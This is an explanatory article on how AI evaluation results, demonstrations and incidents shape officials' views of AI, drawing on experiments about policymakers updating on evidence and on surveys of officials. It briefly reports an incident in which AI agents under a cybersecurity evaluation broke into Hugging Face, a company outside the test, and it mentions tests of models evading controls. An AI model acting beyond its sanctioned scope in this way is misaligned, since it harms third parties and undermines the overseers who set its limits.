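# Evaluation results and policymakers' views of AI progress, with the record of dismissed technology forecasts

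## What it means for an official to change their view of AI

Public officials decide how governments buy, fund and regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and they learn most of what they know about it from other people. Companies and outside testers publish scores, campaigners arrange demonstrations, newspapers report failures, and forecasters predict when further advances will come. Many officials doubt some or all of this, and researchers have run experiments and surveys on whether evidence changes these officials' minds. Experts and officials have more than once dismissed a technology forecast that later came true, and people who warn about AI cite those cases as a reason to listen now.

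"Changing one's view" of AI can mean several things. An official may decide that AI systems are more capable than they had thought but keep voting as before, or may back a new law without changing any beliefs about the technology. Because these changes can happen separately, evidence of one is weak evidence of the others.

### Evaluation results, demonstrations and incidents

An evaluation result is a measured outcome of testing an AI system on set tasks under stated conditions. In November 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A demonstration shows a capability that someone has picked so that an audience can see and understand it, whether or not anyone measures it.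 An aide gives a demonstration by using today's voice-cloning software to play a senator a copy of the senator's own voice. An incident is an event outside a test in which an AI system did something unintended or harmful. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as METR reported that August. This was an incident because Hugging Face was not part of the test, even though the agents started inside it.

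An official can infer different things from an evaluation result, a demonstration and an incident. An evaluation result includes the number of attempts, so it shows how often the system succeeded. The person who stages a demonstration can rehearse it and leave out the failures, so the audience learns that the system can do something at least once, but not how often. Nobody stages an incident, so it is hard to dismiss, but a single incident is a poor guide to how often such incidents happen.

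Most evaluation results reach officials as benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and the score is usually the share that a system completes. A score of 70% on a hundred coding problems is hard to interpret, because the reader does not know how difficult the problems were or whether going from 70% to 80% is a large improvement.

The task time horizon is an attempt to express scores in human terms. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced it, defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure.

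 METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model on the same tasks, six times per task, and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In symbols, if *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the horizon and *b* the steepness of the curve:

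chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

A model with a horizon of four hours and a steepness of 1 has a 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%, chance of succeeding at a one-hour task and a 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, chance at a sixteen-hour task.

METR (2026), in a January note by one of the paper's main authors, warned against taking a four-hour horizon to mean that the model can work alone for four hours, or that an employer can hand it any four-hour job. The note estimated the horizon of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Most of the tasks come from software and research, and horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by sight. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tenfold increases differ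 in difficulty, with the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Five things that can change

Suppose Dana Whitlock, a fictional deputy director in a national digital ministry, spends a week reading test results. Her views before and after might look like this.

| What can change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability belief: what she thinks AI can do | Software tasks that take a person minutes | Software tasks that take a person hours |
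| Forecast date: when she expects a named milestone | AI matches experts at most desk work in 2050 | The same milestone in 2035 |
| Judgement of risk: how likely she thinks serious harm is | 2% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years | 4% |
| Policy position: what she says government should do | No licences for large AI models | No licences for large AI models |
| Action: what she does with her powers | Keeps the testing budget flat | Keeps the testing budget flat |

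Whitlock opposes licences because she thinks they would shield the largest companies from competition. Nothing she read bears on that, and the finance ministry fixed her budget in the spring, so she is not being stubborn. After a newspaper scandal, her minister might also order her to double the testing budget, and she would do it without changing her beliefs. In both cases, someone who saw only the budget would misjudge whether her beliefs had changed.

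National security practitioners report a similar difference between what they think and what their institutions do. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners between April and July 2026, 87% of whom were serving or had served in the US government. Of the respondents, 63% expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most fields, by 2032. 87% put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 10% or higher. Among those who gave both their estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they found acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level. Respondents broadly wanted guardrails but had little confidence that institutions were ready to deliver them, which the foreword calls a "gap between judgment and action".

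The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey, and the organisers sought out people with relevant expertise, so the percentages do not represent officials in general. Still, they show that people can estimate the risk as high while institutions have yet to act on it.

### Kinds of sceptic

A capability sceptic doubts that AI systems can do, or will soon do, what others claim. Evaluation results are direct evidence on this question if the tasks resemble the work in dispute. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they often do not. He says benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and agents do far worse on the messy work inside companies. Some of the best evidence on that point comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimated that the company's agents raised their success rate on real research tasks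 from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These are a company's estimates about its own products. Taken at face value, they support Naam on the level of ability, since agents still failed more than half the time, but a capability sceptic also has to explain why success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

A danger sceptic accepts that AI has the capability but doubts that it leads to serious harm, so another high score gives this person no reason to change their view. In its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5*, METR (2026) examined whether that model would dramatically speed up AI research. It stated that it had not tried to assess the model's alignment, meaning roughly whether the model pursues the aims its developers intend. A danger sceptic could therefore accept the whole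 summary and still doubt the danger. Incidents are relevant to this doubt, as are tests of whether a model evades controls when nobody has instructed it to. Some danger sceptics, however, argue that no company would release such a system, or that a government would step in. No test of a model can settle that, though the record of what companies and governments did after earlier warnings might.

A motive sceptic distrusts a claim because the person making it stands to gain. For this sceptic, the conditions of a test matter more than the score. METR carried out the Opus 5.5 work under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic, the model's developer, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed it off. In a larger study, which followed on 5 November 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as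 fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish called proprietary, and critics questioned whether METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. More data of the same kind would not satisfy motive sceptics. Tests on public models come closer to satisfying them because outsiders can repeat the tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published later that month, reports evaluations of public models only. An admission against the speaker's own interest would also carry weight.

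Whitlock belongs to another group, people who accept the risk but think regulation would do more harm than good. They may agree with the most worried researchers about what AI can do, so an advocate's frightening demonstration would not address their objection. Evidence about the effects of rules could change their minds, such as what compliance cost in places that adopted them, whether small firms left the market, and whether the rules prevented any harm.

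### How far a view should move

Updating means changing a probability in response to evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an official gives a 5% chance to the claim that AI will be able to do most of a cyber-defence team's work by 2028. The official then sees a test result that had an 80% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Multiplying the official's original odds of 1 to 19 by 4 gives odds of 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%.

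The official has more than tripled their estimate but still thinks the claim is probably false. If a pollster asked them before and after whether the claim was likely, they would say no both times. An official can therefore update their estimate correctly with little or no visible change.

People who already believed the claim should also change their view only a little, since the same result takes someone from 90% to 97%. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, wrote that METR's November findings led him to only "minor updates" because he had made the major ones earlier. To an observer, his small change looks the same as a sceptic's.

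The official can also use the rule to work out how much doubt about a company's motives should weaken the evidence. If the official thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would publish an impressive result even if the claim were false, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 80/60, or about 1.3, and the result raises the official's probability from 5% to less than 7%. Repetition can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. A second, independent result with a ratio of 4 would raise the probability from 17% to about 46%, but a second newspaper story about the first result should hardly raise it.

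Officials have to estimate the likelihood ratio themselves, and two careful people can disagree about it. An observer therefore can't tell from the size of a change in view alone whether an official was obstinate or right. A fairer test is whether officials change their views more in response to strong evidence than to weak evidence.

### Evidence that a view has changed

Randomised experiments are the best evidence that a piece of information changed someone's view. A researcher randomly assigns officials to read either a test result or something else, then compares the two groups' answers. With enough people, the groups start with similar opinions on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce comes from the material. The usual weakness is that the experiment doesn't reproduce the conditions of an official's job. An official who answers differently ten minutes after reading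 a paragraph may have forgotten it by the time a bill comes up, and the experiment leaves out the influence of lobbyists.

Repeated surveys rank next. Asking officials the same questions at two dates can reveal a shift under real conditions over months or years, but not its cause. For example, local officials' support for regulating AI rose after the release of ChatGPT, but much else happened in the same period. The respondents may also differ between rounds unless the researcher returns to the same people. A single survey, such as the one by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, measures views at only one date, so it cannot show change.

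Process tracing means judging what caused a decision from the order of events, the records and the rival explanations. If a test result led a minister to act, the minister must have heard of it before deciding, so a diary showing otherwise rules the explanation out. Having heard of it in time is only weak evidence, since ministers hear of many things. A private minute from the same week that records the result as the reason would be much stronger evidence. It would have a high likelihood ratio, because such a minute would be unlikely to exist if the real cause were an election or pressure from an ally.

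Process tracing ranks last because it covers one case at a time, the records are often secret, and officials tend to remember having had good reasons. But it is often the only way to study the actions of a whole government. Researchers cannot run a randomized experiment in which one British cabinet sees a dangerous test result and another does not. To explain why the US and UK governments acted as they did after the 2026 tests of Anthropic's Mythos model, they have to work from the sequence of events and the documents.

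## How far officials update on expert evidence in general

Most experiments on how officials respond to evidence concern subjects other than AI, such as needle exchanges, charter schools and tax letters. They are still a useful guide to how an official might respond to an AI evaluation result, because the researchers randomly chose who saw the evidence and then measured what changed. On average, officials changed their views in the direction of the evidence, but they differed a good deal in how far their views moved and whether they acted on the evidence.

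A common worry is that politicians engage in motivated reasoning, judging evidence by whether they like its conclusion. A council member who dislikes rent control might accept a weak study against it and look for flaws in a strong study that supports it. Politicians could be more prone to this than other people because they have party lines to follow and past votes to defend. But they also have a reason to get the facts right, since a mistaken policy can hurt the people they represent.

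To identify motivated reasoning, researchers look for officials who treat welcome evidence differently from unwelcome evidence. A small change of view is not proof of motivated reasoning, because it can be correct under Bayes' rule.

### Partisan issues

*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) reports this kind of test on 690 local and state policymakers in the United States, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. The study used three expert findings that suit the parties differently: needle exchanges do not increase drug use, genetically modified foods are safe to eat, and rent control does not increase the overall availability of affordable housing.

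For each issue, a randomly chosen group read one sentence reporting that experts at several universities had reached the finding. Everyone then guessed what share of the relevant experts believed it and rated their own support for the policy. The between-subject result compares the people who had read the sentence with those who had not. Lee then showed the sentence to those who had not read it and asked them the same two questions again. The within-subject result compares their answers before and after reading it. The table shows how far the answers moved towards the experts, as a percentage of the full scale.

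| Issue | Guess about experts: between groups | Guess about experts: same people, before and after | Policy support: between groups | Policy support: same people, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges | 10 | 14 | 4 (not statistically significant) | 3 |
| Genetically modified foods | 8 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Rent control | 14 | 16 | 9 | 5 |

The largest change in policy support was 9% of the scale, or about half a step on a seven-point scale from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". Officials' guesses about experts' views mostly moved further, but they are weaker evidence of persuasion because the sentence had just told officials what some experts had concluded. An official could raise their guess without agreeing with the experts.

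Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts on the main measures, and Lee concluded that policymakers update towards the evidence whether or not it suits their side. However, when Lee recoded the answers in the study's online appendix as simply with or against the experts, the sentence about rent control raised the share on the experts' side from 49% to 70% among Republicans, but from 13% to 18% among Democrats. Some officials also could not increase their support. Of the Democrats who had not read the sentence about needle exchanges, 45% already strongly supported them. Lee accepts in the appendix that the data cannot rule out motivated reasoning.

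Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, checked the study for the Institute for Replication, which re-runs published research. Using Lee's public code, they found the results "nearly perfectly replicable", apart from a few minor inconsistencies between the code and the article. A calculation error is therefore unlikely to explain the findings. But they used the same 690 people's answers, so they did not test whether other officials would respond the same way.

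A newer experiment with different officials comes closer to answering that. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* is the researchers' own summary of the study, which involved 232 elected local officials, including mayors, county commissioners and school board members. Each official saw either strong evidence (several studies with large samples) or weak evidence (a single small study or an anecdote) on two of four policies. Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, roughly double the largest effect in Lee's study, while weak evidence hardly changed support.

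Conservative officials found even the strong evidence on cash assistance less persuasive than other officials did, but ideology made little difference on two of the four policies. The 232 officials surveyed came from a database of more than 15,000 local officials, and those who answer a survey about policy research may like research more than their colleagues do.

Both experiments included rent control. Lee's sentence made officials less favourable to it, while the strong evidence in the newer study made them more favourable by over a point. The two sets of evidence need not conflict, since a policy can help existing tenants without increasing the housing supply. Still, officials followed whichever evidence the researchers showed them, so whoever selects the evidence has a lot of influence.

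In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues found that giving Danish politicians more evidence could strengthen the influence of their prior attitudes. One possible reason is that a longer body of evidence gives readers more to choose from than a single sentence from experts does.

Even when officials in both parties accept evidence, they may remain as far apart as before. In *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, Lee, Nyhan and colleagues compared 743 state and local officials with 2,000 members of the American public in 2017, asking both groups eight factual questions on topics such as voter fraud, climate change and the unemployment rate. The officials were more accurate on all eight, by 9% to 16% of the scale. Yet the gap between Republican and Democratic officials was generally as wide as the gap in the public, and on voter fraud it was wider.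 A single survey cannot show what caused the gap, but the result fits with the experiments. If both parties move the same distance towards the evidence, both become more accurate and the gap stays the same.

### How much weight officials give to a new result

When the evidence is a number, researchers can measure how far someone moves towards it. If *w* is the weight a person gives to a new study:

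new estimate = (1 − *w*) × old estimate + *w* × study's result

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the study, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted its result outright.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, measured the weight that 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, gave to research evidence. Each official estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their municipality. They could then learn the result of one real study by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. Nearly all were willing to give up some tickets, and on average they offered 45 out of 100.

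On average, officials who saw a study's result moved their estimates about one-third of the way towards it. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations, the usual unit for effects on test scores, and then read a study that found 0.1 would typically end up at about 0.3. Responses varied a lot, with 28% of officials not changing their estimate, 15% moving away from the study's result, and 13% moving past it. Some of this variation arose because the survey accepted answers only in steps of 0.1, which could hide a small change or make it look larger.

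We can't say whether one-third was the right amount, because the researchers did not ask officials how sure they were to begin with. They found that officials gave more weight to studies with large samples, though probably not as much more as Bayes' rule would require. They found no sign that officials responded more to good news about the programme than to bad news.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, did find such a bias. They surveyed 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, two large development lenders. Only 21% were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff who run aid programmes. Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, which revealed what they expected and how confident they were. Vivalt and Coville then showed them invented study results, randomly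 set above or below each respondent's expectation, with wide error margins, narrow ones or none.

People updated more when the results were better than they had expected, and they paid too little attention to the error margins. Together, these biases could leave someone expecting an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule would give from the same starting point, with a range of plausible effects 31% too narrow. Policymakers were no more biased than researchers in how they updated, but they started out expecting larger effects and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes.

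The result may differ from the Brazilian one because the data were invented or the mix of people was different, and the Brazilian test for good-news bias was not very precise. The two studies agree more closely on uncertainty, since people in both distinguished too little between precise and imprecise results. Vivalt and Coville found a partial remedy. People responded more to a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw the equivalent error margin.

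All of these measurements took place within minutes of people seeing the evidence, but Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, followed up with participants after six weeks. In the study, 2,079 officials in US state and local education agencies predicted how much charter schools in a particular city, which are publicly funded but operate independently of the local district, would raise maths scores. Their average guess was a gain of 0.03 standard deviations. Nakajima then randomly assigned the officials to see nothing, a prediction of 0.04 from other policymakers, an estimate of 0.25 from researchers, or the researchers' estimate with a short explanation of how they had reached it.

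The explanation described school lotteries. When a charter school has more applicants than places, it draws names at random, so researchers can compare children who won a place with children who didn't. Because the draw is random, a later difference in their scores is unlikely to come from one group having more motivated parents.

At first, officials gave the researchers' estimate a weight of about 35% with or without the explanation, compared with 25% for the prediction from other policymakers. Six weeks later, the weight had fallen to 7% among officials who had seen only the number, but to 20% among those who had also read the explanation. An official who started at the average guess of 0.03 would have risen to about 0.11 straight away. After six weeks, they would have fallen to about 0.05 without the explanation, or just under 0.08 with it.

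This suggests that same-day results, including those from Lee and from the local officials, may overstate how much of an effect lasts. It also suggests that people remember a finding better when they understand where it came from, but officials did not seem to look for such explanations. When Nakajima asked them to choose between hypothetical studies, they preferred large studies and studies of places like their own, but had no clear preference for lottery-based studies over simple comparisons of pupils.

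### From beliefs to policies

Hjort and colleagues also ran the best available test of whether research changes what governments do. At a national convention, they invited 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter went through studies showing that the letters increase payment, and the mayors left with a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff whether they were sending such letters.

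In the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32% were using the letters. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so the average effect across everyone invited was about 4 points. A single talk was still affecting what municipalities did more than a year later. Beliefs about the letters also changed lastingly, including among the municipalities' tax staff, whom the session had not directly reached.

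The experiment cannot prove that the evidence persuaded the mayors. Some may have just learned that reminder letters existed, and a recommendation from the same presenter without the evidence might have worked just as well. The session could also have made mayors think harder about unpaid taxes in general. The researchers doubt this, because the mayors did not become more likely to adopt another common tax policy, financial incentives for paying.

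Nakajima found no matching change among education officials. In the six-week survey, officials ranked the education issues their agencies should prioritize, after being told that the agencies would consider their answers. Those who had seen the evidence on charter schools did not rank charter schools significantly higher, even if they worked in districts like the one in the study. The evidence did change some of their beliefs. When asked what informed their views on charter schools, 35% of officials who had read the explanation mentioned research, compared with 18% of those who had seen no evidence.

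The difference between the two studies makes sense given the decisions officials faced in each. Reminder letters are cheap, and a Brazilian mayor has wide personal power over local policy. A mayor who learns that the letters work knows to send them. An education official can come to believe that charter schools raise maths scores and still not support them, because they think that teacher shortages are more urgent or that charter schools harm the pupils who stay behind.

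### When evidence threatens an official's own programme

Briscese and List (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, studied officials who, unlike the mayors and education officials, had to admit that something they were already doing had failed. Many US states offer small payments to persuade families to open college savings accounts, but nobody had tested the payments in a randomised trial. With the Illinois State Treasurer's Office, Briscese and List emailed 7,500 people, offering them nothing, $10, $50 or $100 to open an account. Four people opened one. In a larger trial, 21 of 150,000 people did.

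Before releasing the results, the researchers surveyed 143 officials from state treasury offices and similar agencies, and offered them a chance at a gift card for accurate predictions. The officials expected about 5% of people to open an account without a payment, which would have been more than 90 of the 1,875 people in that group, but only one person had. The researchers showed the pilot results to a random half of the officials and asked everyone to predict the larger trial. Officials who had seen the pilot results expected the most effective payment to raise sign-ups by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 20 points among those who had not.

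This correction is far larger than the one-third weight in Brazil, probably because the evidence was more direct. The officials had just seen the outcome of a trial and were predicting the results of a bigger version, whereas the Brazilian mayors had to work out what a study in Jamaica or Michigan meant for their own towns.

The officials' views of the payments in general changed less. When later asked how well such incentives work in their own states, those who had seen the results were somewhat more doubtful than those who hadn't, but the difference was at best borderline significant statistically. Officials whose own organisations used the payments were less likely to call them ineffective. They may have been defending a past decision or may have known of other evidence that supported it, and the survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

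Briscese and List also report that the disappointing result reduced officials' appetite for experiments, but the evidence for this is thin. Officials who had seen the result rated their interest in a meeting about future research at 60%, against 67% for the others, and 4% rather than 11% clicked on links about running trials. The sample was so small that either difference could plausibly be due to chance. Contrary to the reported drop in appetite, officials who had seen the result gave more of an imaginary $100,000 to trials of new ideas (about 31%, against about 21% for the others) and less to expanding or repeating the failed scheme. The researchers also had not registered their analysis of the officials' survey in advance, so they had more freedom to choose which results to emphasise.

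Officials have some reason to fear a bad result. In a matching survey of 1,200 members of the public, people who learned that the payments had failed still supported policy experiments but lost trust in the competence and integrity of the agency that ran the trial. A short explanation of why such results are useful restored some trust in the agency's competence. An official could therefore fully accept a result and still not want another test.

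Party conflict, the gap between believing something and acting on it, and earlier commitments all help to explain why these studies' results differ. We cannot tell how much each factor matters, because no experiment here varied them one at a time and the studies took place in different countries with different kinds of officials.

### What carries over to AI

Some of the findings should apply fairly directly to AI evaluation results. Officials are likely to respond to strong evidence, to forget a bare score within weeks, and to pay too little attention to its error margin. Neglecting the error margin matters a good deal for time horizons, because theirs can be very wide. An official who remembers only "about five hours" for Claude Opus 4.5 will be far too sure of it. It may help to say how many tasks the estimate rests on, based on Vivalt and Coville's results, and to explain how the testers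 arrived at it, based on Nakajima's. But a time horizon takes longer to explain than a school lottery, and nobody in these studies tried either approach with AI.

Other findings are harder to apply to AI evaluations. Most of these experiments gave officials estimates of what a known policy does. The effect of a tax letter is unlikely to change much from one year to the next, so a mayor can safely act on it the year after hearing about it. An AI evaluation result, however, describes one system at one time. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success on shorter research tasks doubled in seven months, less time than passed between the Brazilian session and the follow-up survey.

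Officials can also go wrong in combining old and new evidence when the quantity they are estimating keeps changing. For example, an official might correctly believe that AI systems can handle one-hour tasks, and the true figure might then double with each new round of testing, to two, four and eight hours. If the official gives each new result a weight of one-third, as the Brazilian officials did on average, their estimate rises to 1.3 hours, then 2.2, then 4.1. After three rounds, the estimate is about half the true figure, and it will stay at about half while the doubling continues, however many results the official reads.

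Averaging old and new studies of a tax letter is sensible because they measure roughly the same thing and each helps correct the other's errors. Old AI results, however, are partly out of date, and an official needs to estimate the trend as well as the level. An official who understood this would give more weight to recent results and expect the next one to be higher. None of the experiments presented a quantity that was changing, so they don't show whether officials would do this.

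The source of the evidence differs too. Hjort and colleagues worked with a nonpartisan association that the mayors already knew, and Lee's sentence cited university experts. An official who doubts AI companies' motives would have reason to give the companies' results about their own systems less weight than the officials in these studies gave academic research.

It is also harder to tell what to do about an AI evaluation result than about most of the evidence in these experiments. A mayor who learns that reminder letters work can send them, but officials who learn that an AI system can complete a five-hour software task might conclude that the government should buy the system, restrict it, or wait. Experiments on AI itself, such as the field experiment with US state legislators, are therefore a better guide to what officials do with this kind of information.

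## Studies of officials' views on AI

One large experiment measured whether US state legislators would look at information about AI, but not whether it changed their beliefs. Surveys of local officials and national security practitioners measure beliefs and policy positions but cannot show what caused them. The studies that come closest to measuring how evidence about AI changes beliefs used members of the public.

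### Getting legislators' attention

In late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). The emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI policy that December. Each office received one of six versions, chosen at random.

Some versions told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control version only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each of these three types came in two forms, one emphasising technological competition and the other ethics.

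Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, and the researchers concluded that the two worked equally well. These are relative increases, so their practical importance depends on how many offices engaged with the control email. A 28% increase would raise engagement from 10% to 12.8%, for example, but from 1% to only 1.28%.

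In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff described stories as "just as persuasive as expert information". However, the experiment measured attention, which people can pay without changing their minds. A legislator might click on a link because they doubt the claim, or an aide might click and never mention it. Someone who was convinced by the email but clicked on nothing would count as not having engaged. Nobody asked the legislators what they believed about AI before or after the email.

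The experiment is still useful because an evaluation result cannot change the view of an official who never reads it. Offices engaged more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff could not randomly assign these characteristics, so something else about the states may explain the differences. Still, it is a practical problem that the legislatures with the least access to expertise were also harder to reach by email.

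In 2021, legislators engaged as much with emails about the ethics of AI as with emails about its economic effects, regardless of party. Few of them had much reason to hold a party line on AI at the time. The study did not test whether an email about an evaluation result would attract as much attention as one about a wrongful arrest.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys American officials for researchers, put the same questions to 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, in November 2022.

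| Share of local officials who thought that | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

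Support for regulation rose by 25 points among Republicans and by 9 among Democrats, whose support started higher and so had less room to rise. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the gap between the parties really narrowed.

At face value, many more officials in 2023 wanted the government to regulate AI, but their expectations of AI and their support for particular policies seemed to change much less. The survey covered how they expected AI to affect such things as jobs, surveillance, mental health and the risk of war between 2025 and 2050. In their main analysis, Hatz and colleagues found no significant change between the years in any of these expectations, or in support for any particular policy, such as a tax on companies' use of robots.

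Their expectations may have been less stable than they appear. To keep the survey short, CivicPulse showed each official only some of the questions, including five of the fifteen on specific policies. The researchers also corrected for the large number of comparisons, which guards against false positives but makes real changes harder to detect. They counted "don't know" as a neutral answer. When they treated it as missing and estimated those answers from the rest of the survey, officials in 2023 expected fewer benefits from AI, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Together with the gloomier answers about 2100, this suggests that some of the officials' beliefs became more pessimistic, though the survey couldn't establish which.

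Democratic and Republican officials held similar views on most of AI's likely effects but differed consistently over what to do about them. Republicans were less supportive of regulating AI in sentencing, auditing hiring software and helping displaced workers. Persuading both parties that AI will have a given effect may therefore do little to settle their policy disagreements.

No group of officials missed ChatGPT, so there is no comparison to show whether seeing what it could do convinced officials that AI needed regulating, though the timing fits. OpenAI also released GPT-4 that year, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, and image generators became widely available. Members of Congress introduced 181 bills on AI in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, and state legislators introduced 191. A county commissioner might have come to favour regulation after trying ChatGPT, after reading about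 job losses, or because colleagues in the state capital were already drafting a bill.

The two surveys also reached different people, so they cannot show whether any individual changed their mind. The party mix does not explain the result, since Republicans, who were less keen on regulation, made up a larger share of the second sample (59%) than of the first (55%). But the officials who agreed to answer in 2023 could have differed in other ways, such as being more worried about AI. The main questions were about AI's future effects, policies and officials' own preparedness, so the answers are little evidence of what officials thought AI could already do.

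Hatz and colleagues included one small experiment. Before the question about AI's effect up to 2100, a randomly chosen group of officials read that some children born in their community today might still be alive then. Their answers were an estimated 0.12 points more positive on a five-point scale (95% interval −0.03 to 0.27), so the prompt may have had no effect. Because it contained no information about AI, the result is a poor guide to how officials respond to evidence. It does show that researchers can include a randomised experiment in an ordinary survey of officials.

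Many of these officials might welcome more information. Just over half said they did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, compared with 30% who did. However, 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, which gave them little reason to study test results.

### National security practitioners in 2026

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. These respondents were much closer to decisions about AI. Their median government experience was ten years, and more than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

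Of the respondents, 63% expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence by 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. They expected artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to follow about five years later. The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. A quarter of respondents put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more.

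The institute sometimes summarized these answers more strongly than the data supported. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would escape human control within ten years. But the median estimate was 33%, so at least half of respondents thought it no more likely than one in three.

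Respondents agreed far more about some policies than about the risk of losing control of AI. Ninety-six percent said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70% wanted to ban AI from taking military action autonomously. Officials may not need to agree on the risk to support policies like these, since people who put it at 15% and people who put it at 75% can both support a rule against AI launching missiles.

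Profession may also affect how people interpret the evidence. Seventy percent of respondents said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing biological weapons. Melissa Hopkins, an adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said at the launch event that she usually found less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Security officials may have seen intelligence that biologists have not, or their work may have trained them to look for threats, but the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

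The institute sought out respondents for their expertise, and they were willing to answer more than 70 questions about AI. Officials who consider AI overhyped and not worth their time would be unlikely to take part. Even in a random sample of 111 people, the 63% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. But there is often no other data. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who worked on the survey, said her organisation had found this group very difficult to reach in the past.

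Someone sceptical of the motives behind the survey would also consider its funding. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. Its head of AI and national security spoke at the launch and recommended policies. The Institute for Security and Technology says that the authors alone are responsible for the analysis and that funders do not determine its conclusions.

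The survey's dates limit what it can show about the effect of AI results. It opened on 30 April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, and closed on 15 July, just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Because every respondent answered after the first event and before news of the second, comparing early answers with late ones could not measure the effect of either. The comparison could reveal a drift between April and July, but with an average of about ten responses a week, even a fairly large drift would be hard to distinguish from chance.

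### Experiments on members of the public

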